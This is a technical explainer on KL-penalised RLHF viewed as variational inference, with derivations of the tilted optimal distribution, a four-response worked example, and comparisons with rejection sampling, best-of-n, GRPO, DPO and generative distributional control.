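# Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as variational inference, compared with rejection sampling and best-of-n sampling

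## Background: language models, rewards and the three methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model so that people prefer its answers. Developers usually train a second model to score answers as human judges would, then train the language model to earn high scores while penalising it for drifting from its starting point. The best solution to this penalised objective is known to be a reweighted version of the starting model. Developers can therefore also draw answers from the starting model without training it further, and use the scores to decide which ones to keep. Rejection sampling reaches the same solution this way, and best-of-n sampling comes close.

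### Language models as probability distributions

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y1 to yT:

π(y|x) = π(y1|x) × π(y2|x, y1) × … × π(yT|x, y1, …, yT−1)

If the first token has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.2 given the first, the two-token response has probability 0.1.

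Drawing a response from a language model takes little compute, and so does calculating the probability of a given response. Listing all possible responses is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens. Any quantity defined as a sum over all responses therefore has to be estimated from samples or derived algebraically.

We use the reinforcement learning term policy, written π, for any rule that gives a probability to each response to a prompt. A trained network is a policy, and so is the rule "run the network ten times and return the longest answer", although we can't read that rule's probabilities off directly. The reference model, π0, is the language model before we apply a reward.

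### Reward models

A reward model r takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its training data are usually comparisons, because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that a judge prefers y1 to y2 depend only on the difference between their scores:

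P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = exp(r(x, y1)) / [exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2))] = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, so a difference in reward is a log odds. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

To build the scorer, developers commonly take a language model and attach a small output layer that produces a single number. They then adjust it to minimise, on average over the comparisons,

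−log σ(r(x, yw) − r(x, yl))

where yw is the response the judge preferred and yl is the other one. If the scorer puts the preferred response ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it puts that response behind by 1, the loss is 1.31.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so the comparisons cannot fix the zero point of the scale. Adding 10 to every score changes neither the predicted preferences nor which policy is best. Doubling every score, however, makes the predicted preferences more lopsided and gives the reward more weight relative to any fixed penalty.

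The formula also places all responses on a single scale, so it cannot represent a group of judges who mostly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It treats people who disagree as one average judge, yet disagreement is common. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training data with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%.

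Accuracy also depends heavily on how much the two answers differ in quality. In *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's open chat models, the helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly better. When they had marked the difference as negligible or were unsure, it matched them 54.7% of the time, barely better than chance. This is a concern for anyone who plans to pick the best of many similar candidates. The learned score is a proxy reward, and the true reward is the quality it is meant to measure.

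### KL divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average log ratio of their probabilities, with the average taken under the first distribution:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)], summed over all responses y

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and a new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

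KL(π‖π0) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For the same pair, KL(π0‖π) is 0.511 nats. Missing responses also affect the two directions differently. KL(π‖π0) is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, when π drops one of the two responses, but it is infinite when π produces a response that has zero probability under π0.

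For real language models the sum has far too many terms to compute, but we can estimate it by drawing responses from π and averaging the log ratio. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Training code can therefore apply a KL penalty one token at a time and still penalise the divergence between whole responses.

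### The RLHF pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out the version that became standard, starting from the language model GPT-3. First they fine-tuned it by supervised learning on human demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, which gave the reference model. Next, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs of responses, and these pairs trained the reward model. Finally, they trained the language model on another 31,000 prompts with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that samples responses from the current policy and shifts probability towards those that score well, in small steps. Each episode consisted of one prompt, one response and one reward, with a per-token KL penalty to keep the model from over-exploiting the reward model. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter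 model to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. The smaller model, one of the InstructGPT models, was also trained with an extra term that favoured ordinary pretraining text, so the plain penalised objective describes it only approximately.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats RLHF as one component of a training process that has since grown longer. Developers now add large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so the reward doesn't have to come from a model of human preferences.

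### Three ways to use a reward

KL-penalised RL trains the language model to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π0)

where E is the average over responses y drawn from π. The coefficient β is an exchange rate between nats and reward. At β = 0.1, a policy that moves one nat further from the reference model has to gain at least 0.1 in expected reward for the move to pay. The team behind *Llama 2* set β to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for its two larger ones. Such numbers mean little on their own, because the right β depends on the scale of the reward, and Meta's team had rescaled its rewards first. Notation varies as well: some authors write η or τ for the same coefficient, and others use β for its inverse.

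Rejection sampling does not change the model's weights. It draws responses from π0 one at a time, accepting each with a probability that rises with its reward, until it accepts one. With the right acceptance rule, the accepted responses follow exactly the distribution that maximises J.

Best-of-n draws n responses from π0, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward.

None of the three methods can produce a response that the reference model could never produce. KL-penalised RL would give such a response an infinite penalty, and the two sampling methods would never draw it.

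### What "rejection sampling" means

The phrase "rejection sampling" has at least three meanings in this literature. In statistics, it refers to the accept-or-reject procedure just described. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) credits this procedure to John von Neumann and distinguishes it from best-of-n.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used the term "rejection sampling" differently in *WebGPT*, which describes a system that answers questions with the help of a web browser. Under the label "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)", they drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) still gives the two names as synonyms.

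The third meaning of rejection sampling includes training on the selected samples. In *Llama 2*, "Rejection Sampling fine-tuning" means choosing the best of K samples for each prompt and then fine-tuning the model on those choices. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using the same kind of selection, typically from 10 to 30 samples, to produce fine-tuning data. Lambert, in the textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling*, uses the phrase only for this loop of generating, filtering and training, and describes best-of-n as a closely related method that does not change the model.

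Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that many authors say "rejection sampling" when they mean best-of-n, and define the two separately. Rejection sampling accepts or rejects each draw on its own and partly by chance, so the number of draws varies and a middling response is sometimes accepted after a better one was rejected. Best-of-n takes a fixed number of draws and returns the one with the highest score. Its output depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every reward doesn't change it, but doing the same in rejection sampling at a fixed β changes the target distribution.

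Statistical rejection sampling and best-of-n coincide at one extreme, which may be part of why people use the same name for both. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies an approximate form of rejection sampling to 64 candidates per prompt. As β approaches zero, the acceptance rule becomes stricter until it accepts only the highest-scoring candidates. Liu, Zhao and colleagues interpret β as the degree of distrust in the reward model, and under that interpretation best-of-n corresponds to trusting the reward completely.

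Below, "rejection sampling" means the statistical procedure, and "best-of-n" means returning the highest-scoring of n samples. Training on selected samples is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT).

### A four-response example

Real response spaces are too large for hand calculation, so it helps to have a toy case in which every quantity is a short sum. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses:

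| Response | Reference probability π0 | Reward r |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 |

The reference model's expected reward is 0.50 × 0 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.75. Its most likely response has the lowest reward of the four and its least likely response has the highest, so there is plenty of room for any of the three methods to increase the expected reward.

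### Training against sampling

Nakano and colleagues made an early comparison of best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning on a real system. They applied both methods, with the same reward model, to a 175-billion-parameter model that they had trained to imitate human demonstrations. Best-of-64 answers beat the starting model's answers in 68% of comparisons, while answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty did so in 58%. Combining the two methods brought no significant gain over best-of-n alone.

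The comparison was uneven because best-of-64 had 64 attempts at each question and the trained model had one. Nakano and colleagues suggest that the extra attempts were especially useful because web browsing is unpredictable, and more attempts let the system visit many more sites and evaluate what it had found with hindsight. They also found that reinforcement learning helped somewhat when less computing power was available for each answer.

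PPO adds compute during training, while best-of-n adds it every time the model answers a question. *Llama 2* reports that one PPO iteration took about 330 seconds for its 70-billion-parameter model, and that each model was trained for between 200 and 400 iterations. That comes to roughly 18 to 37 hours on a large cluster, in addition to the compute for the reward model. After training, each answer takes a single sample. Best-of-64 also needs the reward model but skips the PPO run, and it has to generate and score 64 samples for every answer. Even if both methods produced equally good answers, a developer with a few hundred hard questions could reasonably choose best-of-64, and one with a billion daily requests could reasonably choose PPO. Whether the answers are equally good depends on which distribution each method samples from and how much the reward can be trusted.

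## How KL-penalised reinforcement learning performs variational inference

KL-penalised RL aims at the tilted distribution π*, defined by multiplying the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute π* over all possible responses, so training instead adjusts a network until its distribution is as close to π* as possible. This is a form of variational inference, which replaces a distribution that is hard to work with by the closest member of an easier family. Here, the family consists of the distributions that one network can represent with different weights.

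The formulas below leave out the prompt x, because they apply to each prompt separately.

### Maximising reward without a penalty

Without the KL penalty, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, because any probability on a lower-scoring response would reduce the average. In the four-response example, it returns D every time, for an expected reward of 3. If several responses tie for the top score, any division of the probability among them is equally good, including giving it all to one.

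Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse". It would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly and an algorithm that tried every response, so better reward models and more exploration don't remove it. They cite earlier work in which models trained to maximise reward lost fluency and diversity on translation, summarisation, code generation and other tasks. Whether collapse onto a truly best answer would be bad is disputed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces collapse to the expected-reward objective itself. On that account, a KL penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse without removing it, and developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

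### Deriving the tilted distribution

With the penalty, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π0(y)]

Both sums run over all responses and have π(y) as a weight, so we can merge them and take out a factor of −β:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) { log[π(y)/π0(y)] − r(y)/β }

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log{ π(y) / [π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)] }

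This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator doesn't sum to 1. Call its sum Z, and divide by Z to get a proper distribution:

Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The denominator is then Z π*(y). Substituting it and separating out log Z gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

This identity holds for every policy π. The term β log Z doesn't depend on π, so maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*). That divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only optimum, and its value of J is β log Z. The argument holds only if Z is finite, which it is whenever rewards have an upper limit.

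For any two responses a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β]

For a reward model trained on comparisons, the reward of a minus the reward of b is the predicted log odds that a judge prefers a to b. At β = 1, the odds of a against b under π* are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by the predicted odds that a judge prefers a to b. In the example, the reference model produces D a tenth as often as A, and the predicted odds that a judge prefers D to A are about 20 to 1, so π* produces D about twice as often as A.

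### The example at β = 1

The weights π0(y) exp(r(y)) for the four responses are 0.500, 0.815, 1.108 and 1.004. They add up to Z ≈ 3.428, and dividing by Z gives π*:

| Response | π0 | r | π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 0.293 |

The most likely response is now C. D has a higher reward, but it started at a third of C's probability, and one extra unit of reward multiplies its relative weight by only 2.72. The expected reward rises from 0.75 to about 1.76, at a cost of about 0.53 nats of divergence from the reference model. The difference, 1.23, equals log Z, as the identity requires. We can check the identity on other policies too:

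| Policy | Expected reward | KL(π‖π0) | J | KL(π‖π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Equal probabilities | 1.50 | 0.31 | 1.19 | 0.04 |
| Always D | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.23 |
| π* | 1.76 | 0.53 | 1.23 | 0 |

In every row, J and the last column add up to 1.23. The policy that maximises reward alone scores worse than the unchanged reference model.

The table includes two divergences that are easy to confuse. KL(π‖π0) is the penalty in the objective, and its value at the optimum is usually above zero. KL(π‖π*) measures how far the policy is from the target. Training minimises this second divergence, but its value is usually unknown because it depends on Z. At the start of training, KL(π‖π0) is zero and KL(π‖π*) is 0.48. A successful run increases KL(π‖π0) to 0.53 and reduces KL(π‖π*) to zero.

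### Bayes' rule and the evidence lower bound

Bayes' rule computes a posterior by multiplying a prior by a likelihood and dividing by a normalising constant called the evidence. The formula for π* has the same structure, with π0 as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and Z as the evidence. But a likelihood has to be the probability of some observation, and a reward isn't the probability of an observation.

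Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial on a framework called control as inference, supplies the missing observation by adding an artificial yes-or-no variable, O. O = 1 means that the behaviour was "optimal". For a complete response, the definition is

P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β)

A probability can't exceed 1, so rewards have to be zero or negative. Subtracting the largest reward from every reward ensures this and leaves π* unchanged. In the example, the rewards become −3, −2, −1 and 0, and the probabilities of O = 1 are 0.050, 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Averaged over the reference model's responses, P(O = 1) is about 0.171. Bayes' rule then gives D a posterior probability of 0.05 × 1/0.171 ≈ 0.293, the same as before.

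The variable O is never observed, and the exponential form of its likelihood is a modelling choice. The Bayesian interpretation becomes literal when the reward is itself a log probability. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With this reward and β = 1, π* is the reference model conditioned on its text being inoffensive.

Variational inference usually works by maximising a lower limit on the log evidence, known as the evidence lower bound. To derive it here, we multiply and divide by π(y) inside the sum:

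log P(O = 1) = log Σ π(y) { π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) }

The right-hand side is the logarithm of an average over π. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

log P(O = 1) ≥ E[r(y)]/β − KL(π‖π0) = J(π)/β

KL-penalised RL therefore maximises β times an evidence lower bound on log P(O = 1). The gap between log P(O = 1) and the bound is exactly KL(π‖π*). With the shifted rewards, log P(O = 1) is −1.77 and the reference model's bound is 0.75 − 3 = −2.25, so the gap is 0.48, the same as in the table.

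Levine also describes how conditioning on success can favour the worse action. Suppose one action always yields a reward of −1, while another yields 0 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action has a much worse average reward, −5. But the average of exp(r) is 0.50 for the risky action and 0.37 for the safe one, so conditioning on O = 1 favours the risky action. This happens because exact conditioning treats lucky outcomes as if the agent could choose them. Levine avoids the problem by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy change. The problem doesn't arise when a language model writes a single response, because the next state is the text so far plus the token the model chose. It can return when the model uses a search engine or talks with a person, because the model doesn't control their replies.

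### Where the objective came from

The penalised objective came to language models from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalised for departing from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to recurrent networks that wrote melodies and text descriptions of molecules. The prior was a network trained on data, and the paper added rewards for qualities such as following the rules of music theory. Its objective was E[r]/c − KL(π‖π0), which is J divided by β if c = β.

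They compared it with a simpler method that added log π0(y) to the reward. This method also favours responses that are likely under the prior, but its optimum is deterministic. In our example, it would always return C, which has the highest r + log π0. The simpler method leaves out entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that subtracting KL(π‖π0) is the same as adding the policy's entropy and the average of log π0.

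Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the objective to fine-tune a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with a reward model trained on human choices. They stated the formula for the optimum but justified the penalty on practical grounds. The penalty acted as an entropy bonus, kept the policy in the range where the reward model was valid, and kept the text coherent and on topic in their tasks of continuing a story in a given style.

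Korbak and colleagues then argued that the penalty follows from the inference problem. They separated the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it. Training is one way to approximate π*, and filtering samples from the reference model is another. Korbak's later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats RLHF as a special case of matching a model to a chosen distribution.

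### What happens as β approaches zero

As β falls, reward differences count for more. In the example, D's probability under π* is 6% at β = 10, 29% at β = 1 and 99.99% at β = 0.1. To find the limit, we can subtract the highest reward, r_max, from every reward:

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) exp[−(r_max − r(y))/β]

As β approaches zero, the exponential shrinks to zero for any response below the top score and stays at 1 for top-scoring responses. The limiting distribution is therefore the reference model conditioned on getting the top score.

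This matters most when a program marks answers right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0), as in training on mathematics. The tilt then multiplies the odds of being right by exp(1/β). Suppose that in our example C and D are right and A and B are wrong. The reference model is right 20% of the time, while π* is right 40% of the time at β = 1 and 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1. Right answers all have the same reward, so C remains three times as likely as D at every β. As β approaches 0, the probability of C approaches 0.75 and that of D approaches 0.25.

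At β = 0, always returning C, always returning D and returning the 3-to-1 mixture are equally good policies. An arbitrarily small penalty breaks the tie in favour of the mixture, which is the closest to the reference model of all policies that are always right. Its divergence is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats, compared with 1.90 for always returning C and 3.00 for always returning D.

Right answers that are very rare under the reference model also stay rare after conditioning. If a right answer starts with a probability of one in a million and the reference model is right 20% of the time, conditioning can raise that probability to at most five in a million. *SAGE* (2026) describes this suppression of low-density answers as a drawback that comes with stable training, because the update multiplies reference probabilities and so limits exploration.

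### How PPO and GRPO approach the target

Training needs a direction in which to change the network's weights. Differentiating J gives

∇J = E[ (R(y) − b) ∇log π(y) ], where R(y) = r(y) − β log[π(y)/π0(y)]

The average is over responses drawn from the current policy. R is the penalised reward, and b is a baseline, such as the average R, which reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. An algorithm can sample responses, compute R for each, and raise the probability of those whose R is above b. The network can move towards π* without anyone computing Z, because Z doesn't appear in the update.

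At the start of training π = π0, so R is just the reward, which is 0 for A and 3 for D. As D becomes more common its penalty grows, and as A becomes rarer it gets a bonus. When π = π*, R has the same value for every response, β log Z, which is 1.23 in the example. No response is better than average, so the expected update is zero.

PPO usually trains a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), common in training on reasoning problems, draws a group of responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The two methods also tend to apply the KL penalty differently. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that RLHF with PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, as in the formula for R. GRPO adds a KL estimate to the loss and differentiates it directly.

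This seemingly minor choice changes the target. The sampled responses depend on π, so the derivative of an average over them has to account for changes in which responses the model draws. Differentiating an estimate on fixed samples leaves that part out. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out the consequences. If the estimate is the plain log ratio log[π(y)/π0(y)], its derivative averages to zero, so there is no penalty at all, only added noise. GRPO's estimate is π0(y)/π(y) − 1 + log[π(y)/π0(y)], which has the same average and usually less noise. Its derivative turns out to be that of KL(π0‖π), with the distributions the other way round. The optimum is then

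π(y) = β π0(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In our example at β = 1, λ is about 3.09 and the probabilities of A to D are 0.16, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.56. D is almost twice as likely as under π*, and J is 1.05 instead of 1.23. Tang and Munos confirmed the difference in small experiments where they could calculate both optima. With more samples per update, the policy came steadily closer to the second optimum, while its distance from π* levelled off. For real language models, even this second formula is only a guide. A loss that adds up separate token-level penalties ignores how an early token affects the later ones, and doesn't correspond exactly to either divergence between whole responses.

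It is less clear whether this matters in practice. Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems using several forms of the penalty. The only version they tested with a correct gradient subtracts the log ratio from the reward. It gave stable training and the best results, on mathematics and on science questions outside the training topic. Training was often unstable when they differentiated the log ratio. It collapsed when they subtracted GRPO's estimate from the reward, but was stable when they used that estimate in the loss, as GRPO does.

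Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, recommend the opposite for reasoning models, which is to penalise each token only for its own divergence. The correct gradient also penalises each token for the divergence of all later tokens, but they find that this doesn't help when responses are long and rewards are reliable. They acknowledge that the whole-response penalty may seem more correct for the stated objective. These findings are compatible to some extent, because benchmark accuracy doesn't measure closeness to π*. A method can miss π* and still produce a better model, but the formula for π* then doesn't describe that model.

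### Why a network may not reach the target

Even with the right gradient, training can end before the policy reaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a 124-million-parameter model and a known reward, a classifier's score for positive sentiment. They estimated the best achievable reward at each KL divergence by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training episodes, the number used in their main experiments, PPO's reward was still well below the optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could make this comparison only at modest divergences, because larger ones would have required too many samples for the reweighting.

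They also noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values of KL(π‖π0). For a given reward and β there is only one π*, so runs that had all reached it would have the same divergence. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, such as 10 nats for the sentiment task.

This is difficult partly because the model learns only from its own samples. The reference model in our example produces D 5% of the time, so about two in three groups of eight samples contain no D. Without a sample of D, training gets no direct information about how good D is.

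Another part is that π* is easy to describe for whole responses but hard to produce one token at a time. The correct probability of a token depends on the average of exp(r/β) over everything the reference model might generate after it. Suppose responses A and C begin with "Yes", while B and D begin with "No". The reference model starts with "Yes" 65% of the time. The average of exp(r) is 2.47 after "Yes" and 5.20 after "No", so π* starts with "Yes" only 47% of the time. A real network has to predict from the text so far such averages over a vast number of possible continuations, and there may be no setting of its weights that does this exactly.

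The formula for π* gives some probability to every output the reference model can produce, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from this that a KL penalty prevents collapse. But π* is the optimum over all distributions, and training can only reach those the network can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, under this restriction, a small β can cause collapse.

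Suppose a network can't represent the model conditioned on being right, and can represent only two other policies. One gives varied answers, is right 95% of the time and is 2 nats from the reference model. The other repeats a few safe answers, is right 99.9% of the time and is 12 nats away. The repetitive policy earns 0.049 more reward but diverges by 10 more nats, so it has the higher penalised objective whenever β is below 0.0049. As β approaches zero, any advantage in accuracy eventually outweighs any difference in divergence. This is a qualitative prediction, and how often it applies to real networks is an empirical question.

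### Reverse and forward KL

The direction of the divergence also affects what a network learns when it can't match π* exactly. KL-penalised RL minimises the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), which averages over the model's own responses and is large when the model produces something that π* almost never does. Missing a good response adds comparatively little to the reverse KL, because the model never samples that response. The forward KL, KL(π*‖π), averages over the target's responses and is large when the model misses something that π* often produces.

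Suppose π* produces nonsense 0.1% of the time and otherwise splits its probability equally between two good styles of answer. One network produces the first style 99.8% of the time, the second style 0.1% of the time and nonsense 0.1% of the time. Another network produces each style 40% of the time and nonsense 20% of the time.

| Network | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always the first style | 0.68 | 2.76 |
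| Both styles, 20% nonsense | 0.88 | 0.22 |

Reverse KL is lower for the network with one style, and forward KL is lower for the one with both styles and more nonsense. A network that matches π* exactly has zero divergence in both directions, so the choice of direction matters only when the match is imperfect.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity in reasoning models to reverse KL. It says that forward KL would cover more of the target but needs samples from π*, which it considers intractable. However, samples from the reference model can stand in for samples from π* if they are weighted by exp(r/β), and minimising forward KL then amounts to supervised learning on the weighted samples. The weights can be very uneven. In our example, one draw of D counts as much as 20 draws of A at β = 1, and as much as 10 trillion at β = 0.1. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) gives a similar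 formula that weights samples from the current policy, which helps more as that policy approaches π*. Korbak and colleagues point to generative distributional control, which minimises forward KL and gets results comparable with KL-penalised RL.

Many papers, including *SAGE*, use "reverse KL" for the penalty KL(π‖π0), while Tang and Munos use it for KL(π0‖π). Here, "reverse" and "forward" always refer to the divergence between the policy and π*.

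### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for π* also makes it possible to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took its logarithm and solved for the reward:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π0(y)] + β log Z

This isn't immediately useful, because Z is unknown. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels:

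P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ( β log[π*(y1)/π0(y1)] − β log[π*(y2)/π0(y2)] )

In the example at β = 1, the log ratio is 1.77 for D and −1.23 for A. The difference is 3, which equals the difference in their rewards.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces π* in this expression with the network π and trains it to predict the judges' choices. For a preferred response yw and a rejected response yl, the loss is

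−log σ( β log[π(yw)/π0(yw)] − β log[π(yl)/π0(yl)] )

This is the usual reward-model loss, with β log[π(y)/π0(y)] in place of the reward. At the start of training, every log ratio is zero, so the loss for each pair is ln 2, or about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the network currently ranks wrongly. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or beat it on summarisation and dialogue.

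DPO and KL-penalised RL have the same optimum, π*, if the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons cover all the responses, and the network can represent any distribution. In practice they can differ. DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons and, unlike PPO, doesn't sample from the model during training. It also fits preference probabilities instead of minimising KL(π‖π*), so the two methods can reach different approximations to π* when the network can't match it exactly.

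## What the inference reading explains and where it is disputed

KL-penalised RL and variational inference towards π* are the same optimisation problem, so no experiment can show that one description is right and the other wrong. One can still be more useful than the other, because they suggest different explanations when a trained model turns out badly. Korbak and colleagues prefer the inference description, mainly because it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it.

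### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues call the two steps modelling and inference, and either can fail while the other succeeds. Suppose that D, in the four-response example, is a confident falsehood that the reward model overrates. The tilted distribution at β = 1 then gives a falsehood 29% of the probability, and a better training algorithm would only reproduce the error more faithfully. If D is instead a good answer that never turned up during training, the target is fine and the algorithm has failed. More human judgements would help with the overrated falsehood but not with the missed answer. Developers can sometimes tell which problem they have by drawing samples from π* without training and reading them, because bad samples mean that the target is bad.

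Exponentiating a reward is only one way to define a target. For a chatbot that must never swear, Korbak and colleagues suggest setting the probability of every response with a swear word to zero and rescaling the rest. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proposes choosing a success rate μ and working out β from it. If the reference model is right with probability p, then

1/β = log[μ/(1 − μ)] + log[(1 − p)/p]

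A target success rate of 90% requires β = 0.228 when the reference model's success rate p is 10%, and β = 0.455 when p is 50%. When p is already 90%, it requires no tilt. A fixed β therefore produces different target success rates on different problems. At β = 0.455, the target success rate is 90% on problems where p is 50%, and 50% on problems where p is 10%.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β. They also say that it doesn't yet explain a regularity that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022, which is that expected reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of KL(π‖π0) during RLHF. The tilted distributions do have a similar property. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. For large β, tilting raises the expected reward by about σ²/β and costs about σ²/(2β²) nats, so

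increase in expected reward ≈ σ √(2 KL(π*‖π0))

In the four-response example, σ is 0.89 and the tilt at β = 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.53 nats. The formula predicts an increase of 0.91, and the actual increase is 1.01. The formula would explain the regularity if a training run passed through tilted distributions with decreasing β, but real runs need not do so.

### The double dissociation

Korbak and colleagues also argue that RLHF works because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises a reward. In what they call a double dissociation, the method fails without the divergence but still works without reinforcement learning.

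Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues gave an example of this failure in 2021. They rewarded a language model with 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. A single mention earned the full reward, and many different sentences could include one, but the model ended up repeating the word as often as possible, with very little variety.

The same work also introduced generative distributional control (GDC). A developer states conditions that the model's output should meet. A condition can apply to every text, such as "mentions Paris", or to a proportion, such as "half of the biographies are about women". GDC's target is the distribution closest to the reference model that meets these conditions. This target is again a reweighting of the reference model. If 10% of the reference model's biographies are about women, reaching half means multiplying the odds of a biography about a woman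 by 9.

GDC then minimises the forward KL. If π* now stands for GDC's target, the update direction is

−∇KL(π*‖π) = E[ (π*(y)/π(y)) ∇log π(y) ]

where the average is over responses drawn from π. With the four-response target at β = 1, the weights π*/π at the start of training are 0.29 for A, 0.79 for B, 2.15 for C and 5.86 for D. They all approach 1 as the policy approaches the target. It is tempting to call these weights rewards, but their average under π is 1 for every policy that can produce all the responses, so there is no expected reward to maximise. GDC minimises a divergence without being reinforcement learning in disguise, and Korbak and colleagues are right about that.

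Their conclusion is less secure. GDC shows that matching a distribution can work without RL, but KL-penalised RL could still owe its success to something else, such as the penalty slowing the policy's changes while the reward model is still accurate. GDC also needs someone to specify which outputs are good, though it uses conditions instead of a reward. In theory, unpenalised reward maximisation has degenerate optima, but the theory doesn't predict how quickly a training run reaches them, and developers now train many reasoning models without a penalty.

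### Whether diversity should come from the reference model

Korbak and colleagues hold that a language model shouldn't always give the same response, even if that response is truly the best. This is a judgement about what language models are for, which mathematics can't settle. If a model is choosing an action and its reward is correct, choosing at random can only make the result worse. Someone who asks for ten story ideas does want variety, but that is because the tenth idea is worth less if it resembles the other nine. A reward that took the earlier ideas into account would directly encourage variety. Staying close to the reference model reproduces the variety in its training text, which may not be the kind the user wanted.

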